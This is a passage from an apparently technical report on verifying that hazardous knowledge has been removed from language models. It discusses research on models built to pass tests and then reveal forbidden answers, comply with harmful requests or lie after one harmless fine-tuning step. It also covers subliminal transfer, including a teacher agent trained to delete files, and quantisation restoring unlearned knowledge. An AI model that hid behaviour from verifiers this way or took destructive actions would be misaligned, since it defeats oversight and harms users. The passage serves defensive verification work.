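| Gradient for w1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Gradient for w2 | −0.1 | −1 |
| New w1 | 1.01 | 10.001 |
| New w2 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| f(1) after the step | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

The first model moves slightly towards the target of 1.1. The second overshoots it because the large w1 produces a large gradient for the small w2, so one step doubles w2. If the forbidden answer were 2.00, both models would avoid it before the step and only the second would give it afterwards. This is true only at the chosen step size. A step of about 4.1 would take the first model to 2.00 as well, so neither model strictly meets the definition of robustness, which covers every step size.

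Someone designing the second model could pick the result in advance. The weights (20, 0.05) also compute f(x) = x, and the same step takes them to 5.00. With only one hidden unit, however, no choice of weights can make the answer land below 1.02. A wider layer removes this restriction. For one training example (x, y) with error e, and a step of size η, the answer to another question x₀ becomes

f(x₀) − ηe[(x·x₀) W2M⁻¹W2ᵀ + (W1x)ᵀM(W1x₀)] + a term that doesn't depend on A

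where M = AᵀA. The original answer f(x₀) doesn't depend on A either, but the bracket does. Bakman and colleagues show that with two or more hidden units, a suitable A can make the updated answer equal any chosen number. Hiding several answers means solving one linear equation for each of them. A layer with h units supplies h + 1 unknowns, which is why wider networks can hide more.

The full proof assumes squared loss and an update that changes only the last two layers, though Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to many other loss functions. The proof also requires that the model makes some error on V and that the training examples have some overlap with the forbidden question, conditions that real data would almost always meet.

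### The same effect in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain pairs of matrices that behave like W1 and W2. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, points out that doubling an attention layer's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim rescaled such pairs throughout a partly trained model with 123.8 million weights, which changed the model's error on held-out text by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more training steps, the edited model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.62, while an unedited copy had 20.84.

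Computers store weights with limited precision, so in practice the rescaled models aren't quite identical, but the difference is tiny. In *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), 48 rescalings of a medium-sized GPT-2 model changed none of the top predictions checked. Among 72 rescalings of a larger version, the worst changed 0.05 per cent of the top predictions checked.

Kim's edited models learned less well but did not reveal a chosen secret. Nobody has yet built a large language model that is an exact twin of a safe one but gives a chosen forbidden answer after an update. Bakman and colleagues used a different method for their language models and list exact twins as future work.

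### Language models built to fail

The method resembles ordinary fine-tuning with two goals. At each stage, the training program measures how well the current model gives acceptable answers. It also calculates what the weights would be after one training step on a fixed set of harmless examples, and measures how well a model with those weights gives the forbidden answers. It then adjusts the current weights to improve both results. The harmless set was 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and responses.

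Bakman and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, two open-weight chat models, and made fragile versions for three kinds of test:

- For privacy and unlearning, they used questions about invented authors. The model had to withhold the answers before the update and give them afterwards.
- For jailbreak safety, the model had to refuse harmful requests before the update and comply afterwards. Another model judged whether each response was safe.
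- For honesty, the model had to answer trivia questions normally before the update and lie afterwards.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B before and after one step on the 32 Alpaca examples, with a step size of 0.0001.

| Test | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts recovered | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 1.00 |
| Safe responses, Aegis 2.0 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.93 → 0.54 |
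| Safe responses, AdvBench | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.09 |
| Safe responses, HarmfulQA | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.43 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.55 → 0.06 |
| Correct answers, Natural Questions | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.13 |

Mistral 7B behaved similarly. Its fragile versions went from 0 to 1.00 on the forgotten facts, from 0.95 to 0.04 on AdvBench and from 0.61 to 0.13 on TriviaQA. The fragile privacy models still did well on questions about real authors and general facts, so the update had not simply damaged the models.

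The privacy result is the closest of the three to a removal claim, but also the least surprising, because the fragile models had trained on the facts they later revealed. The perfect score shows that a model can store answers without revealing them. The safety and honesty tests used questions that were not in the training data, and the hidden behaviour still appeared.

Some data the builders had not used also triggered the failure. A different sample of Alpaca examples did so in every test. Dolly, another collection of instructions, did so in most, although the fragile Llama model still gave honest answers and the fragile Mistral model revealed only 17.5 per cent of the forgotten facts. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mostly did not trigger the failure. After a step on GSM8K, the fragile Llama model still gave safe responses to 92 per cent of the AdvBench requests and revealed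 none of the forgotten facts.

A single step on GSM8K was enough to make a model unsafe when the step size was larger. Bakman and colleagues built another fragile Llama model for a step size of 0.001, and that one step raised its average AdvBench score from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). A step size of 0.00001 was too small for the method to work, and the resulting models either failed the tests before the update or didn't change after it.

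More training did not reliably fix the problem. The share of safe responses from the fragile Llama safety model on AdvBench fell from 95 per cent before any update to 32 per cent after 200 training steps on Alpaca examples it had not been trained on before.

To test the second theorem, Bakman and colleagues measured how many random sequences a model could hide until an update. They varied the number of trainable weights by fitting adapters of four sizes to Llama 3.2 3B, and the number of hidden sequences rose roughly in line with adapter size. This supports the prediction about trainable weights, but the experiment didn't compare small and large models.

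### Possible is not the same as common

Bakman and colleagues show that a model can pass every test and then fail after one harmless update step. They trained their models to be this fragile, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases or estimate how often such failures happen by accident.

Milder fragility also arises unintentionally. Ordinary unlearned models can recover removed knowledge within a few fine-tuning steps. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) found another case while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason through mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 worked solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95 per cent of the test problems. After Sheikh trained each version's adapter further on everyday instructions, the version trained on repeated solutions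 fell to 86.0 per cent, while the other stayed at 94.8 per cent.

Sheikh's experiment shows that two models with equal scores can respond very differently to the same later training, even when nobody has tampered with them. The amount of skill lost varied widely across repeat runs, and nothing Sheikh measured before the later training predicted which losses would be large. The experiment isn't direct evidence about hazardous knowledge, because it measured the loss of a skill and a removal claim fails when a model gains one.

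The weights can also drift towards the lopsided arrangement in the scalar example. Kim examined Pythia 410M, a public research model, and found that some paired matrices in its deeper layers came to differ in size by a factor of up to about six during normal training. It is unknown whether such imbalance makes removed knowledge easier to recover.

Extreme fragility is unlikely to appear by accident in a filtered model, because the model should have no suppressed answers that training on harmless text could uncover. Bakman and colleagues had to supply the forbidden answers during training. A developer who wanted to hide virology in a model they claimed was filtered would have to train it on virology, so the removal claim would be false from the start. The developer of an unlearned model, however, may honestly believe the material is gone even if it is only suppressed.

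### What weight access adds

The theorem covers tests based only on a model's inputs and outputs. The twin models have different weights, so a verifier with access to the weights can compare them.

To counter simple rescalings, Kim adjusts each pair of matrices until both are the same size, which does not change the model's answers. Two models that differ only by such a rescaling then have the same weights and, if the optimiser's internal state is also adjusted or reset, learn in the same way. When Kim treated the edited model this way at the restart and regularly during training, it finished within 0.02 of the unedited copy's perplexity. But the theorem allows A to be any invertible matrix, and equalising sizes does not undo every such change. There is also no reason to expect it to repair models that someone has trained to be fragile.

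For unlearned models, a verifier can look at which weights the unlearning changed. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, score whether the change falls mainly on weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for everything else. The reasoning is that a weight gets no gradient when its input is inactive, so training on harmless text that leaves the input inactive can't move the weight back. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned after retraining, so higher scores usually meant less recovery. For a simpler measure, how far the weights had moved, the correlation was only −0.36.

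This score could help a verifier decide which models need closer testing, but it requires the weights from before the unlearning as well as after, and a filtered model has no earlier version to compare. It is also poor at ranking methods that change nearly all the weights slightly, including RMU and most other common methods. Chen and colleagues did not test it on models built to deceive a verifier.

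### Testing after sample updates

A verifier with the weights can also run the experiment directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model on data like that of a likely update, repeating the original tests on the copy and discarding it. Che and colleagues recommend this kind of tampering even for models that customers will reach only through an API. Sheikh likewise advises developers to test a model after its next stage of training.

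Harmless training data makes the result easier to interpret. As with benign relearning, any hazardous knowledge the model shows after fine-tuning must already have been in its weights, so the removal claim was wrong. Fine-tuning on hazardous material instead measures how much effort it takes to teach the model what it lacks.

Tests before the update are still needed to show whether the original model meets the claim and to provide a baseline for the tests after it. Without that baseline, a verifier who found hazardous knowledge in the updated model couldn't tell whether the update had made it accessible.

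Whether a trial update exposes the failure depends heavily on the sample used. A verifier would have passed the fragile Llama models after one step of size 0.0001 on GSM8K, but would have caught them at once with Alpaca examples. Testing several kinds of data and more than one step size would therefore be much safer than running a single trial. The failure also persists, so the verifier doesn't have to stop after exactly one step to see it.

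Passing tests after sample updates is still evidence only about similar updates. Bakman and colleagues did not try to make their triggers narrow, so their experiments don't show how well a developer could hide a failure from a verifier who tries many datasets. In principle, a developer who knew the sample updates in advance could train the model to behave well after all of them. Secret test questions don't help against an exact twin of the original model, but they can help against fragile models like those of Bakman and colleagues, which aren't exact twins and might answer an unfamiliar question differently.

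### How much depends on trust

Suppose a verifier has to decide whether a model is robust or is a fragile one that behaves identically before the update. Both would get the same score on any black-box test, so a perfect score doesn't change the odds between them. A verifier who thought the robust model was 99 times as likely before the test should still think so afterwards. All of that confidence comes from what the verifier knows about the developer and the training process.

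A verifier with good reason to trust the developer can set planted failures aside, because planting one takes deliberate effort and, in a filtered model, the hazardous data that the developer says it left out. The remaining risk is ordinary fragility, which the developer may not know about. Black-box tests before the update are useful evidence if they come with an account of how the developer removed the knowledge. The developer could also run the sample updates itself and report the results. If it relied on unlearning, those results should carry more weight than the model's score before the updates.

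A verifier who doesn't trust the developer can't rely on a black-box test of the March model to judge models trained from it. The verifier needs either the weights, to choose and run sample updates, or a new test of each updated model. Access to the developer's fine-tuning service would be a weaker substitute for the weights, because a dishonest developer could run the training on a different model.

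The silent update in December is the hardest case for this verifier. The developer chose the training data, step size and timing, so it could have prepared the March model for that update. Any sample updates the verifier tried in March might have missed the trigger. Testing the December model would show directly whether the knowledge had resurfaced, but the verifier would first have to learn that the model had changed.

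## How distillation and synthetic training data pass knowledge to a successor

A successor starts from random weights, so it can't inherit knowledge through its predecessor's weights. It can still acquire that knowledge from its training data, much of which developers now take from other models. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), and the text a teacher writes for training is called synthetic data. If a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from one model and then trains the next on the outputs of a teacher that still has it, the knowledge could return without anyone adding a hazardous document. If the teacher has unlearned the subject, however, distillation can make the removal more durable.

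### Sampled text and output probabilities

To write one token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. A student can learn either from the tokens the teacher picked or from the probabilities behind them. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, give the loss for each method. Let q be the teacher's probabilities, p the student's, and x₁, x₂, … the tokens of a text. When the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, it minimises the ordinary training loss:

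L_text = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

This loss falls as the student gives a higher probability to each token the teacher picked. When the student learns from probabilities, it compares its own with the teacher's for every token v in the vocabulary, at every position t:

L_prob = τ² Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The sum over v is zero only when the two models agree exactly. Raising the temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

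Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. A student trained on sampled text will usually receive only "Canberra", while one trained on the probabilities also receives the values for Sydney and Melbourne. At τ = 2, the setting Borkar and colleagues used, the three probabilities become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, so Sydney and Melbourne have more influence on the student.

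Sampled text carries the same information as the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, L_text equals L_prob at τ = 1 plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. With unlimited text, a student would learn the same thing from either method, but in practice it needs far more text to pick up faint patterns in the probabilities.

A developer who rents a teacher through an API usually gets only text. One who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the teacher's text or on its output probabilities, and some newer pipelines don't fit neatly into either method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered personal data and sexual content out of the pretraining text. They later distilled the model from two teachers, one of them dedicated to safety, using on-policy distillation, in which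 the student writes the text and the teachers supply the probabilities. Their filter wasn't aimed at weapons knowledge. But if a developer combined such a pipeline with a removal claim, a verifier who read the distillation text would see only what the student wrote, not the probabilities it learned from.

### What filtering a teacher's text achieves

Knowledge passes most simply when the teacher model writes it in the student's training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a student trained on a teacher's text will be exposed to whatever training data the teacher can reproduce. A developer can filter this text as it would filter web pages.

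Borkar and colleagues measured how much of the text memorised by a teacher model is also memorised by its student. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on one million passages of web text, then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights to match the teacher's probabilities on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The student memorised 706 passages, less than half as many as a model of the same size trained directly on the passages.

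The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that this ordinary small model had not. The student memorised only 18 of them, while a second student, trained on text the teacher had written, memorised 50. Training on sampled text was therefore more likely to pass on exact wording, although both numbers are tiny.

The researchers then deleted the 706 memorised passages from the distillation data and trained a new student with the same teacher. The new student memorised four passages, all of them new. The teacher could still recite at least 694 of the deleted passages, but the student didn't pick them up from the teacher's probabilities on other text.

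Hazardous knowledge is harder to remove. Most of the 706 passages were repetitive, predictable text that models memorise easily, and the researchers knew exactly which ones to delete. A student that can't recite a laboratory protocol may still have learned its content from other descriptions.

Under some conditions, probabilities do reveal facts that the student never saw. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, gave small networks data with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The simplest case shows how the leak works. Suppose the teacher has d weights w and gives the answer "yes" to an input x with probability q, where

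log [q / (1 − q)] = w · x

The student receives x and q, so each example gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights. With d independent examples, the student can recover every weight and then give the teacher's answer to every input, including the memorised ones that the developer held back. Yes-or-no labels would provide far less information about the weights.

In one experiment, the teacher memorised points randomly assigned one of three labels, and the student trained on 60 per cent of them. The student got about 30 per cent of the remaining points right when trained on plain labels, which is no better than guessing, and about 50 per cent when trained on the teacher's probabilities. A small transformer that learned sums from a teacher's probabilities eventually solved every sum held back from its training.

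Large language models are far from this situation. A million passages can't determine 12 billion weights, which may be why so little leaked in the experiment by Borkar and colleagues. Still, a verifier can't assume that the student hasn't learned a fact just because the developer deleted every document containing it.

### Benchmark knowledge in lists of numbers

More surprisingly, a teacher could pass on knowledge through text unrelated to that knowledge. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Gemma model with 4 billion on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Each model then taught one student of its own size and one smaller student.

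The teaching material was either number sequences or answers to everyday questions from the Dolly dataset. Students learned from either the sampled text or the probabilities, which makes four channels. The table gives the students' percentage scores on GPQA Diamond.

| Student | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 24.20 | 27.27 | 26.26 | 27.27 | 29.80 |
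| Qwen 0.6B | 26.26 | 29.80 | 29.29 | 31.31 | 29.80 |
| Gemma 4B | 29.29 | 31.31 | 28.79 | 35.86 | 35.86 |
| Gemma 2B | 25.25 | 29.29 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 28.79 |
| Average | 26.25 | 29.42 | 28.15 | 31.06 | 31.06 |

Student models trained only on numbers the teacher generated gained 3.17 points on average, and those trained on its ordinary text gained 4.81. Taken at face value, these results mean a developer could filter every mention of a subject out of a teacher's text and still pass on some of the teacher's knowledge.

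The evidence is weaker than it looks. The Diamond set has only 198 questions, so 3.17 points is about six questions. For a model that scores 28 per cent, the number of questions alone gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, and Mansurov and colleagues trained most of their students only once. All four students gained from number text, but they answered the same 198 questions, so their results aren't independent. The students also started close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

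Some of the gain came from the extra training itself. As a control, Mansurov and colleagues distilled the smallest Qwen student from a teacher with no benchmark training. After training on number text, the student's score rose by 2.02 points with the control teacher and 3.54 points with the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions. The result for ordinary text is more convincing, because the student gained nothing from the control teacher and 5.05 points, or ten questions, from the benchmark-trained one.

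The researchers repeated the experiment with ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its test has 1,172 questions, so chance affects the scores less. Number text raised the smallest Qwen student's score from 50.00 to 56.31 per cent, while the control teacher lowered it to 47.44. This is the study's best evidence that something can pass from teacher to student through numbers.

The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, with scores changing by between −0.94 and +0.77 points across all the channels. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain the smaller student's result, since it started at 77.82 per cent and its teacher scored 88.57. A simpler explanation for the larger student is that the teacher had apparently learned nothing to pass on, because it scored slightly lower after its ARC training than the original Gemma model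 had (89.42).

It is also unclear whether the Qwen students learned facts, memorised answers or just got better at handling multiple-choice questions. The Diamond questions are a harder subset of the same benchmark, so the teachers may have trained on some of the questions their students were later tested on.

A student model can score higher after distillation without gaining its teacher's knowledge. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text for *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. Some students learned from a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability, and these often improved more than students of real teachers. When students came to resemble a real teacher, they copied its mistakes more than its correct answers.

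The benchmark study's main weakness as evidence about removal claims is that Mansurov and colleagues added the teachers' knowledge by fine-tuning just before distillation. They suggest that this left a broad signal in all the teachers' outputs. Hazardous knowledge learned during pretraining, from documents scattered among trillions of tokens, may leave no such signal in a list of numbers.

No published study appears to have tested whether distillation can pass hazardous knowledge to a model that had lost it or never had it. The closest is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which examines whether fine-tuning open models on a stronger model's harmless-looking outputs can raise their harmful capabilities. Those open models had been altered to stop refusing requests, not to remove knowledge.

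### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) coined the term "subliminal learning" for transfer through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud's team used a system prompt to tell a teacher model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

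Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on skills, because a preference for owls isn't knowledge. They taught a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no training text could have covered. This teacher model needed 50,000 examples to learn the task. It then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed all digits and task-related words from this text.

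A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on this text learned part of the skill. Its predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the best straight-line formula. A student that learned from the sampled text explained none of the variation, but it did learn to answer in the right format, four whole numbers separated by commas, which the original model almost never did. Some of the benchmark gains from number text could likewise reflect format rather than knowledge.

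Sampled text did pass on a skill that the student already had in a weak form. The same Qwen model counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3 per cent of the time. After training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that counted well, it reached 44.1 per cent, and a different adapter design raised this to 59.8 per cent. Nemotron, a model from another family, learned nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers, though it learned to count well when trained on the task directly.

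If hazardous knowledge behaves in the same way, the risk depends on the student as well as the teacher. A student that still holds suppressed knowledge might recover it from a related teacher's text about other subjects, while one that never had the knowledge would need the teacher's probabilities or text that covers the hazardous subject. Nobody has tested this prediction.

Conditional behaviour is harder to pass on. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase. Students that learned from about 3,000 text examples picked up almost none of this behaviour, while those trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the Dolly dataset refused 57.5 per cent of triggered requests on average. Training on text may pass on conditional behaviour too, but more slowly. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained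 a woman's name. A student learned the rule from sampled number sequences, but only after about 3.4 million of them, and even then it answered in French at most 17 per cent of the time.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for the simpler cases. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's hidden states in a roughly constant direction, which the researchers estimate as

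v = average of h(with the cat prompt) − average of h(with a neutral prompt)

where h is the hidden state. The shift slightly changes every number the teacher writes. To imitate those numbers, the student learns a similar shift, and in a model with the same base that shift also means liking cats. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's hidden states as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Another model represents cats in a different direction, so the same numbers don't teach it the preference.

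This account suggests that a developer's successor is at less risk than a fine-tuned copy. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained small adapters, not when they trained all the weights, as developers do in pretraining. A single direction is also poorly suited to encoding a body of facts. On the neural-network task, Dubiński and colleagues found a direction that matched the student's score on ordinary test inputs. On slightly different inputs, the direction explained only 11 per cent of the variation while the student explained 29 per cent, so the student had learned more than a single direction could supply.

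Teacher and student models don't always need a shared base. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that small networks trained on handwritten digits didn't need closely matched starting weights, as long as their output layers were compatible. The benchmark study also found gains when students were smaller than their teachers and so couldn't share all their weights. But Qwen's developers use distillation to train their smaller models, so the two sizes may be more closely related than they appear.

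### Destructive habits in AI agents

The strongest evidence that filtering can miss something is about the transfer of behaviour, not knowledge. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent, a model that acts through software tools, to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a student of the same type on the rest.

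In tests on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. Part of this rise was unrelated to the teacher's habit, since the rate also rose to 6.9 per cent in a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. The short plans had apparently taught that student to act without investigating.

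When the agents could look around before acting and their commands took effect, the student destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model and 11.2 per cent for the student of the reversible teacher. The size of the effect is uncertain because three training runs in the simpler test gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent.

Dang and colleagues then had a second model read the filtered plans and flag any hint of destruction. This removed one plan out of 1,200, and the students trained on the rest were no safer. The first filter may have contributed to the problem. It had discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans, so the mix of tasks that survived could have carried information that no single plan revealed. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger models learned the habit even when the filter discarded little.

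Some of the habit may also have passed to a different model family. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5 per cent of trials, up from 16.2 per cent, but one of its three training runs ended well below the starting rate. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also reports that removing harmful actions from an agent's training data did not change the student's rate of bad behaviour. It cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between model families despite filtering.

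These findings don't apply directly to removal claims. A preference for deleting things is a small change to choices the student could already make, whereas a student that knows no virology would have to learn thousands of separate facts. But the experiments show that training data that passed both a keyword filter and a model's check can still make a student more like its teacher.

### Students of unlearned teachers

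More encouragingly, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that when a teacher has unlearned a subject, a fresh student can copy its behaviour without acquiring the knowledge of the subject that the teacher still retains.

The researchers first tested whether a student's starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and one from random weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the English-only model. But when the researchers fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow to learn it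 as the English-only model.

The difference arises because L_prob depends only on the two models' outputs. Once those outputs match, the loss no longer drives changes to the weights, so Korean knowledge that doesn't affect the outputs can stay in the bilingual model. The fresh student starts without that knowledge and has nothing to learn it from if the teacher's outputs don't reflect any Korean.

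In practice a developer has no teacher trained without the subject, so Lee and colleagues used teachers that had been put through unlearning. They removed Korean from the bilingual model with three methods, including RMU, and distilled each result into a fresh student. They did the same with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction. They then retrained every model on the removed material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The students relearned the material much more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned it almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

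The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. With the method that worked best on arithmetic, the teacher got 80 per cent of additions and subtractions right but only 1.3 per cent of multiplications and divisions. With RMU the figures were 62 and 6.8 per cent, and the student was less resistant. Unlearning too aggressively can also damage a teacher. *DUET* (2026) reports that students of one badly damaged teacher lost general knowledge and still didn't forget the target material properly.

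Training a fresh student costs about as much as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model,

w = (1 − α) · w_unlearned + αβ · N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to replace. Distillation from the undamaged model then repairs the copy. A higher α erases more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. At its strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80 per cent of the computing cost, and the developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

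Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on hazardous knowledge, using WMDP and a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. They shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise and repaired the model by distillation. Under seven kinds of retraining, the model regained knowledge of biology and cybersecurity more slowly than it did after unlearning alone. However, it scored 4.88 points lower on the MMLU general-knowledge test, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

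The study tested fresh students only with very small models and the removal of a language or a kind of arithmetic. Its test on hazardous knowledge used a lightly damaged copy instead of a fresh student. Every student learned from its teacher's probabilities, so the study doesn't show what happens when a fresh student learns from an unlearned teacher's sampled text.

The choice of distillation text also affects whether the student learns the removed subject. Lee and colleagues could include Korean documents because the student learned only to imitate the teacher's poor predictions of them. Many developers combine L_prob with the ordinary training loss on the documents themselves. If those documents covered the removed subject, the student would learn it directly from them, even if the teacher had forgotten it completely.

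### The March model's successor

The successor in the hypothetical case had two teachers, the March model and a model whose training data nobody filtered. The March model's text should be low-risk because its developer filtered the original training data, which left the model with little hazardous biology to reproduce. This assumes that the model generated the text under the conditions the verifier tested. If the developer gave it web search or a library of scientific papers, it could have copied in material it couldn't have produced on its own.

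The other model learned from the unfiltered web, so its text may contain the removed knowledge. The developer can reduce that risk by filtering the text, but even a small error rate can let through many hazardous tokens. Suppose the model contributed 100 billion tokens, one in a thousand dealt with the removed subject, and the filter caught 95 per cent of those. Five million hazardous tokens would get through, about a sixtieth of the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. If the model contributed a trillion tokens, 50 million would get through, about a sixth of that amount.

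Subliminal transfer is a smaller worry here because the successor doesn't share a base with the other model, it learned from text rather than probabilities, and its developer trained all its weights from scratch. Each of these conditions weakened transfer in at least some of the experiments. The successor is more likely to learn the subject from text that openly teaches it, or from text on closely related material.

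The developer could instead have unlearned hazardous biology from the other model before using it as a teacher. Lee and colleagues' evidence suggests that a successor trained from scratch would then resist relearning better than its teacher, provided the rest of the successor's training data was filtered. If the developer started the successor from the unlearned model's weights to save money, it would lose this advantage because it would inherit the suppressed knowledge, which a short fine-tune might bring back.

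In either case, the March verdict is evidence about only one of the successor's two teachers, so the verifier has to test the successor itself.

### Questions about every teacher

Before choosing those tests, a verifier should ask the developer:

- Which models wrote, rewrote or scored any of the training data, including data that the developer bought or downloaded, and which models taught those teachers?
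- Did each teacher know the hazardous material, had it unlearned the material, or had it never learned it? What tests support the answer?
- Did the student learn from sampled text, from probabilities or from both?
- What weights did the student start from, and did any teacher come from the same base model?
- What instructions, tools and documents did each teacher have when it produced the data?
- What did the developer filter out of the teachers' output, and how many hazardous passages does the filter usually miss?

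The answers are only as reliable as the developer's records. A developer who downloads a public dataset may not know which model generated it, and the verifier should then assume that the model had the hazardous knowledge.

Reading the student's training text is still worthwhile because openly hazardous passages are the best-understood way for knowledge to spread. But the text doesn't contain the teachers' probabilities or identify the student's starting weights, and reading it passage by passage wouldn't have exposed the destructive habit in the agent experiments. Even if a verifier finds nothing hazardous in the text, they should fine-tune a copy of the successor on harmless data and repeat the tests, especially if any teacher contained knowledge of the removed subject.

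## Changes in precision, merging, tools and retrieval

A developer can undo a removal without training the model further. Storing the weights in fewer bits, averaging them with another model's weights or taking out an adapter can each bring back unlearned knowledge. Connecting the model to a search engine can supply the missing knowledge without changing the weights.

### How rounding can restore an old weight

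Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits, as in the 4-bit version of the March model. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so the program that compresses the model has to round. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe a simple version. The program finds the largest absolute value in a block of weights and sets the step size

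Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. It then replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of Δ.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08. The step is then 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Unlearning moves another weight in the block from 0.0320 to 0.0335.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0320 | 0.0335 |
| 8-bit | 0.031875 | 0.03375 |
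| 4-bit | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The change survives at 8 bits but disappears at 4 bits, where every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 becomes 0.03. If this happens to most weights, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the model before unlearning.

Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly because developers want to protect the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that three popular unlearning benchmarks use learning rates, which set the size of each training step, of at most 0.00001. The learning rate in Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003.

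Rounding doesn't cancel the unlearning exactly, because a tiny change can push a weight across a nearby rounding boundary, and the rounded weight then moves by a full step. If the weights are spread evenly and the step is 0.01, a change of 0.0015 moves about 15 per cent of them across a boundary.

### Forgotten novels at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They applied six unlearning methods to models with 7 billion weights that had learned these texts, then compressed the unlearned models. Four of the methods included a term to protect the model's other knowledge. Of the knowledge they were meant to forget, models unlearned with these four methods kept an average of 21 per cent at full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits.

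The table shows how closely each model could continue passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the text it is meant to forget. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more restrained method, makes that text less likely than it was in the original model.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
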